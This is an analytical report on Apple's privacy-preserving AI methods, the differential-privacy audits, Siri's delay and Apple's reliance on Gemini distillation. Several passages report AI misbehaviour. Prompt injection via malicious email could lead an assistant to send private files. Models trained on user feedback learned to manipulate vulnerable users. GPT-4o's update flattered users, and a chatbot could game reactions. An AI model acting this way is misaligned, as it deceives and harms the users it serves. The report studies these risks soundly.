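Weakening the privacy guarantee by raising ε from 1 to 7 made almost no difference to any method on the first two datasets. The remaining loss therefore seems to come less from the noise than from learning through votes on synthetic text, and a company could not recover much of it by accepting weaker privacy.

Synthetic data also puts much less load on the device and moves the heavy computation to the server. In federated learning, each participating device downloaded and uploaded all 82 million parameters in every round. Under POPri, it downloaded about 7 million numbers and uploaded 18,000, and under Private Evolution it uploaded 1,800.

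These experiments did not test Apple's products. They used scientific abstracts and speeches, which are more uniform than private email, and predicting the next token is a different task from summarising a message. The privacy guarantees also differ, because ε = 1 covered everything a simulated user contributed over all the rounds, whereas the values Apple published in 2017 apply to single reports. The researchers also note a limit that POPri shares with Private Evolution. If the language model writes only English and a user's messages are all in Spanish, the user can vote only among irrelevant candidates, and those votes may make the final model worse.

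### The 2017 audit

A device that reports every day can reveal much more than the guarantee for one report allows, because the values of ε add up. Two reports at ε = 2 can reveal as much as one at ε = 4. When Apple introduced differential privacy in 2016, it did not publish its value of ε or say how much the total could grow.

Tang, Korolova and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy Loss in Apple's Implementation of Differential Privacy on MacOS 10.12*, decompiled Apple's code, watched it run, and changed settings to see how the reports changed. They found that each item had a privacy loss, ε, of 1 or 2, values that researchers commonly use. But the system permitted a total of 16 per day across four kinds of data: 10 for links into apps, 4 for new words, and 1 each for emoji and search hints. The Mac did not yet collect the links, so its actual daily maximum was 6. On iOS 10, it was 14.

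The allowance renewed every day, and unused amounts carried over. Someone who typed no emoji for 20 days could send ten emoji reports the next day. The total had no upper limit over the life of a device.

Frank McSherry, one of the inventors of differential privacy, told Wired that with an ε of 14, a single phone report of a one-in-a-million medical condition could raise the odds that the phone's owner has it to roughly even, because e^14 is about 1.2 million. A second day's report would make it almost certain. McSherry compared Apple's protections to handcuffs made of tissue paper, but he also credited the company with being one of the few to try the technique.

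Apple disputed many of the findings. It told Wired that collection was opt-in and that sensitive data, such as health data, had more protection than the researchers acknowledged. It also objected to the way they added up the ε values for different kinds of data, saying it did not link emoji reports to health reports or build profiles of individuals over time. Korolova replied that differential privacy is supposed to protect people even if the company behaves badly, and that Apple could change its other safeguards without users' knowledge.

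Korolova is right about what the mathematics guarantees, but the sum of the ε values is a worst case that would require someone to link a person's reports to each other. Apple's defence is a good reason to think the actual risk was lower than the audit's totals suggest. However, it depends on trusting how Apple runs its servers, and local differential privacy was meant to make that trust unnecessary.

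Apple has since disclosed much more about the older system. In December 2017 it published its algorithms and an ε of 4 for emoji and for websites that strain the Safari browser. Apple's *Differential Privacy*, an overview written for iOS 11, adds daily limits. Each day, a device could send one emoji report at ε = 4, one report at ε = 2 on which types of health data its owner edited, and two reports at ε = 4 for each of several other features. Added up as the auditors did, these limits permit a total ε of at least 30 a day, more than the total Apple had disputed. Apple also said it kept the data for up to 18 months, without identifiers or network addresses. Access Now welcomed these protections but noted that the long-run total still had no limit.

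Imperial College London (2022) described an attack on Apple's counting method that uses many noisy reports from one user. The attacker sorts the possible items into groups and works out which group the user favours. According to Brogan, in *Privacy gaps in Apple’s data collection scheme revealed*, the researchers could infer a user's preferred emoji skin tone and political leanings. The attack fails if nobody can tell which reports came from the same person, so Apple's removal of identifiers is an important safeguard.

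Apple has been less open about Apple Intelligence. Neither the April 2025 post nor the September 2026 notice gives a value for ε, a daily limit or a total over time for the Genmoji and email methods. The figure of "hundreds of people" refers to how many must use a term before Apple can discover it, and doesn't determine how much a series of reports could reveal about one person.

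## Whether avoiding user data has held Apple back

Apple can learn from differentially private statistics that many people ask for a dinosaur in a cowboy hat, but not that Siri misunderstood someone's follow-up question and that the person gave up. A company that keeps its users' conversations can find such failures, see which are most common, and train its next model on better answers. Many commentators believe that Apple fell behind in AI because it chose to do without this data.

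### The case for a handicap

Years before Apple Intelligence, MacRumors' *Apple's Greg Joswiak on Siri* (2017) described a long-standing belief that Apple's commitment to privacy had hindered Siri's development. Joswiak, then a marketing vice president at Apple, called this "a false narrative" and said Apple could personalise its products without exploiting its users.

Mark Gurman and Drake Bennett of Bloomberg made the most detailed case that avoiding user data has held Apple back, in a May 2025 investigation that drew on people inside the company. The blog post *Bloomberg Apple Intelligence report highlights a company at odds* reproduces the main passages. Apple had 2.35 billion active devices, which gave it access to more data on people's searches, interests and communications than many competitors had. But it was much stricter than Google, Meta and OpenAI about letting its AI researchers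 use customer data. Many websites had also told Apple not to train on their pages. The researchers therefore relied more on licensed and synthetic data.

One person familiar with the work complained of having to "fight through the privacy police to get anything done". An executive said that Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, would keep improving because it had all the data from Musk's social network, X, and asked, "What's Apple going to train on?" The blogger who reproduced these remarks found it alarming that anyone at Apple would see Grok as an example to follow, but that objection doesn't refute the claim that Apple is short of training data.

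Gurman repeated the claim a year later, naming Apple's restrictive approach to customer data as a major factor in its failure to catch up, according to Macworld's *Revealed* (2026). Tom's Guide's *Apple's upgraded Siri may be almost two years late* (2026) made the same point, but it summarised the same newsletter, so it is not independent evidence. Much of the public case rests on one reporter's anonymous sources. They were well placed to know, but people whose projects are late have some reason to blame another department.

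Apple's pledge about training left it free to use personal information at inference, so if Siri personalises its answers poorly, the pledge is not an obvious cause. Some people who argue that avoiding user data has held Apple back confuse training with inference. 9to5Mac (2026), for example, described a "huge conflict between AI-powered features and privacy", citing Google's default use of everything it knows about a user across its services.

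Synthetic data is also not as clearly a handicap as it sounds. 9to5Mac's *Apple’s use of fake data to train AI is not as weird* pointed out that companies with plenty of user data rely on it too. To reduce false statements in GPT-4's answers, OpenAI had the model write an answer, list its own errors and rewrite the answer without them, then used the pairs of original and rewritten answers for training. Microsoft trained Phi-4, a small 14-billion-parameter model, on 55 percent synthetic data, and it beat the much larger GPT-4o on mathematics competition problems. That is good evidence that synthetic data can teach reasoning, but mathematical answers can be checked. A synthetic request to Siri may be fluent and still unlike anything a customer would say, so Phi-4's results are poor evidence that synthetic data can teach a company what its users want.

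Anthropic is a better comparison. Until August 2025 it did not ordinarily train on consumer chats either, yet Macworld lists it among the rivals whose features were deeper than Apple's. Evidently, a company could build leading models without that data. But Anthropic had a popular chatbot and could learn from chats users sent as feedback. It then changed its policy, presumably because it expected ordinary chats to help too.

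### Other reasons for Siri's delay

In March 2025, Apple postponed the most ambitious part of Apple Intelligence, a Siri that could draw on personal information across several apps. Axios' *Delays cast a cloud over Apple Intelligence* gives the example of a user asking when their mother's flight lands. Apple had already advertised these features, and according to Heise's *New chatbot Siri*, it later had to pay $250 million to users who sued over the advertising.

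The features did not work reliably. Gurman, quoted by Willison, reported that an Apple executive told staff the technology worked properly only two-thirds to 80 percent of the time. *Why Apple Still Hasn’t Cracked AI* (Tsai, 2025) includes extracts from the Bloomberg investigation, which reported that Craig Federighi tried a test version on his own phone weeks before the planned release and was shocked to find that many of the advertised features failed.

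Bloomberg's main technical explanation was Siri's divided design, not training data. To release new features sooner, Apple had split Siri in two, with old code for tasks such as setting alarms and new code for requests that used personal data. Individual features looked good alone but began to fail when engineers combined the two halves for testing. Nikola Mrkšić, a former Siri researcher, gave a related explanation in Tom's Guide's *Why Siri never worked like ChatGPT* (September 2026), saying that Apple had built the assistant for an earlier era of AI.

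Apple also started late. In Stratechery's *Apple AI’s Platform Pivot Potential*, the analyst Ben Thompson calculated that Apple had spent at most 28 months on Apple Intelligence, counting from ChatGPT's release in November 2022. He suspected that Apple had acted mainly to keep up with the industry, and then tried to launch too much at once. Lack of time cannot be the whole explanation, because Thompson also noted that xAI went from its founding to Grok 3 in 19 months. The Bloomberg investigation traced Apple's hesitation to 2014, when Federighi doubted the importance of AI.

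Willison had a hunch that a security problem caused the delay. An assistant that reads email and can act for the user is vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a message and the model follows them. A malicious email might get Siri to send private files to a stranger. None of the insider accounts Tsai collected confirms this explanation, but Apple still limits Siri for this kind of reason. In AppleInsider's *Siri AI will not get real chatbots until Apple can secure them* (2026), Apple's chief executive, John Ternus, said that the company wanted Siri to do more tasks independently, but only once it was sure that users understood the risks.

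Staff departures are a weaker explanation. The Financial Times counted around a dozen AI employees who left for rivals between January and August 2025, and Ruoming Pang, who ran the team that built Apple's models, went to Meta in July. Most of the departures that Tsai lists came after Apple announced the delay, though they could have made it harder to improve the models afterwards.

The commentator M.G. Siegler compared Bloomberg's account with earlier reports in The Information and The New York Times and concluded that no single cause or person was to blame. That seems right, and the causes may be connected, since executives who doubted the importance of AI had little reason to relax the privacy rules for it. But the split software explains the delay itself better than a shortage of user data does. Employees described features that worked separately but broke when combined, while a shortage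 of data would more likely lead to poor answers from the models.

### Tests of the older server model

Between December 2025 and early March 2026, Dittmar and colleagues used the chat program from their privacy tests to measure the quality of answers from Apple's server model on two standard benchmarks. MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions on a wide range of subjects, and MMLU-Pro is a harder version with more answer options.

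The researchers asked the MMLU questions in two ways. When they first showed the model five questions with their answers, as Apple had in 2024, its scores were noticeably lower than those Apple had published. When they gave no examples but had the model reason step by step, it did much better, scoring between Apple's figures for 2024 and 2025. Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview, at the top of the public leaderboard, was 16.7 to 22.8 percent ahead of Apple's model.

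The gap was wider on MMLU-Pro. Apple's model often gave more than one answer to a question about biology or health, and on engineering, physics and chemistry it tended to produce garbled text or reason in circles without answering. When it reasoned in circles, the median wait for the user would have been 22 seconds. The comparison with rivals is rough, because the researchers took the rivals' scores from the leaderboard and did not know how those models had been prompted.

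Dittmar and colleagues attribute the model's limitations to its "privacy-first design", but they did not test this. MMLU is also a poor test of the effect, because it covers the kind of knowledge that a model learns from textbooks and websites. Training on users' requests to set a timer or soften an email would add very little of that knowledge. Apple had tuned its models for everyday jobs such as rewriting text and summarising notifications, while Gemini 3 Pro Preview was one of Google's most capable general models. Differences in size, computing power and training methods are more likely causes of the gap. The results are also out of date, because Apple has since replaced the model with AFM 3.

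### Apple's evaluation of AFM 3

In June 2026, Apple published comparisons between AFM 3 and its earlier systems. Human graders working for Apple saw two responses to the same prompt and chose the better one. The last column of the table shows the remaining comparisons, in which the graders apparently had no preference.

| New system and task | Preferred the new system | Preferred the older one | Remainder |
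|---|---|---|---|
| AFM 3 Cloud, text | 64.7% | 8.7% | 26.6% |
| AFM 3 Cloud, understanding images | 37.8% | 9.6% | 52.6% |
| AFM 3 Core (on the device), text | 45.6% | 23.3% | 31.1% |
| AFM 3 Core Advanced (on the device), dictation | 44.7% | 17.6% | 37.7% |

Apple's pledge not to train on user interactions still stood at the time. If the company kept it, Apple made a large improvement in one year without that data. The improvement in dictation is striking because recordings of real customers would seem especially valuable for that task. These results contradict the strong version of the handicap argument, that Apple could not make much progress under its own rules.

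Graders compared Apple's new AFM 3 models only with its old ones, on prompts that Apple chose, so the percentages don't measure how far Apple still was from its rivals. They also don't measure how much better AFM 3 would have been with user data. To measure that, Apple would have to train two copies of the same model, one with user interactions and one without, and compare them on new requests, but it has published no such experiment.

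At the same time, Apple greatly increased the scale of pre-training, the first stage, in which a model learns from a huge body of general data. It also expanded the later stages, with more reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, and it had help from Google.

### What Apple gets from Google

On 12 January 2026, Apple and Google announced a multi-year agreement under which Apple's next foundation models would be "based on Google's Gemini models and cloud technology". In their joint statement (Google, 2026), the companies said Apple had concluded that Google's technology offered "the most capable foundation" for these models. Apple thus openly admitted that Google was ahead, but the companies did not explain in the statement why Apple was behind.

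In June, Apple's executives described a more limited role for Google. In MacRumors' *Apple's New AI Models Contain 'None' of Google's Gemini Assistant*, Federighi said that Apple used none of the models Google deploys to its own customers, and did not use Google Search as its source of knowledge. Amar Subramanya, Apple's vice president of AI, said that Apple had trained four of the five models on proprietary data and then refined them "using outputs from Gemini frontier models". Training a model on the outputs of a stronger one is called distillation. In simplified form, Apple sends Gemini a prompt, then adjusts its own model to make an answer similar to Gemini's more likely.

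Subramanya did not describe the fifth and most capable model, AFM 3 Cloud Pro, in the same terms, though he called its quality "similar" to that of Google's frontier models. In its post, Apple says all the models "shared a common initial foundation" but does not say whether that foundation came from Google. The January and June accounts are compatible if Google supplied a version of Gemini that it does not offer to customers, but neither company has confirmed this.

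Distillation makes the June evaluation harder to interpret. Google trains on users' chats by default. If those chats improved Gemini's handling of vague requests, or its match to how long an answer people want, a model trained on Gemini's answers would pick up some of that improvement. Apple would then be benefiting from the data of Google's users, though not of its own.

AFM 3 may have benefited indirectly from the chats of Google's users, but this is an inference, and no one has shown how much of Gemini's quality comes from chats. Heise made a related point in May 2026, writing that Apple could benefit from Google's improvements in training without disclosing its own users' data, for a presumed $1 billion a year. The arrangement would not break Apple's pledge, but it weakens the claim that AFM 3 shows user data to be unnecessary.

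Distillation can also leave gaps in Siri's training, because Gemini can supply good answers but Apple has to supply the prompts. If Apple does not know that people in some region phrase a request in an unexpected way, it will not know to include that phrasing in its prompts.

### What real feedback adds, and what can go wrong

Experiments at other companies give some idea of what Apple was missing. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), Han and colleagues at Meta used people's heart reactions to a chatbot's answers to train a model that predicted which answers would earn a heart. They then rewarded the chatbot for such answers, as well as for helpfulness and safety. In a live test, users gave 28 percent more hearts.

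That is a large gain, but the researchers measured it with the same signal they had trained on. People may give a heart to an answer because it is useful or because it is affectionate. They found that the chatbot could learn to get more hearts without becoming more helpful, and that they had to balance the rewards carefully to prevent this.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues studied a more serious version of the problem in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2025). They trained language models on ratings from simulated users. Even when only 2 percent of those users were easy to manipulate, the models learned to recognise and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else. Because the users were simulated, the study shows that this can happen, but not how often it does in real products.

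OpenAI had a milder form of this problem with real users. On 25 April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered people and endorsed their doubts and impulses. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, which the company published that May, explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward that limited flattery. Small trials with users had gone well, though some expert testers had thought the model's behaviour was slightly off.

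Flattery can come from sources other than ratings. Dittmar and colleagues gave a personality questionnaire to Apple's older server model and found that it tended to agree with any statement, even when two statements contradicted each other. Apple says it trained that model without user interactions.

These cases all concern users' ratings. Users' requests are less risky to train on, because a company can have trained graders or a stronger model judge the answers instead. That way it learns what people ask for without rewarding the model for whatever pleases them. Apple has not said which parts of the newly collected data it uses, or how.

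### The opt-in and the first reviews

Reviewers liked the new Siri before Apple could have trained on any data from the opt-in. Bhutani (2026), in *I spent 48 hours comparing Siri AI to Gemini*, found the June test version imperfect but "off to a solid start". Viticci (2026), in *Siri AI and Apple’s Trickle-Up Strategy*, called it "a much better Siri" after using it for a month and expected its chatbot features to threaten OpenAI. Both wrote before the opt-in existed. Three days after the release of iOS 27, Christoffel (2026), in *Here are 100+ things Siri AI can do on your iPhone*, reported that the technology writer David Pogue had tried 125 requests and was impressed. Any improvement the reviewers noticed did not come from the opt-in, though these are individual impressions, not controlled tests.

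So the opt-in is poor evidence that Apple needed its users' data to build a competent assistant, though it is better evidence that Apple expects the data to be useful from now on. The company is unlikely to have given up its unconditional promise for a trivial benefit. In October 2026, MacRumors reported that a test version of the Apple TV software contained the same request to share interactions, which suggests that Apple wants the data from more devices.

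Apple began asking users for their conversations on the day it released Siri AI, its first conversational assistant. The timing also has an innocent explanation. Before then, even with looser rules, Apple could not have collected long exchanges like those OpenAI was getting from ChatGPT. It had emails, messages and short voice commands, which are useful for other purposes.

Apple has so many customers that an opt-in might not leave it short of data. If the owners of 1 percent of its 2.35 billion devices agreed, it would receive interactions from more than 23 million devices, although many older ones cannot run Siri AI. The data is more likely to be biased than scarce. As with Device Analytics, the people who opt in may not be typical, and they may avoid sensitive subjects once they have agreed. Apple could end up with plenty of data on recipes and football scores but much less on the medical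 or family questions where a bad answer does more harm.
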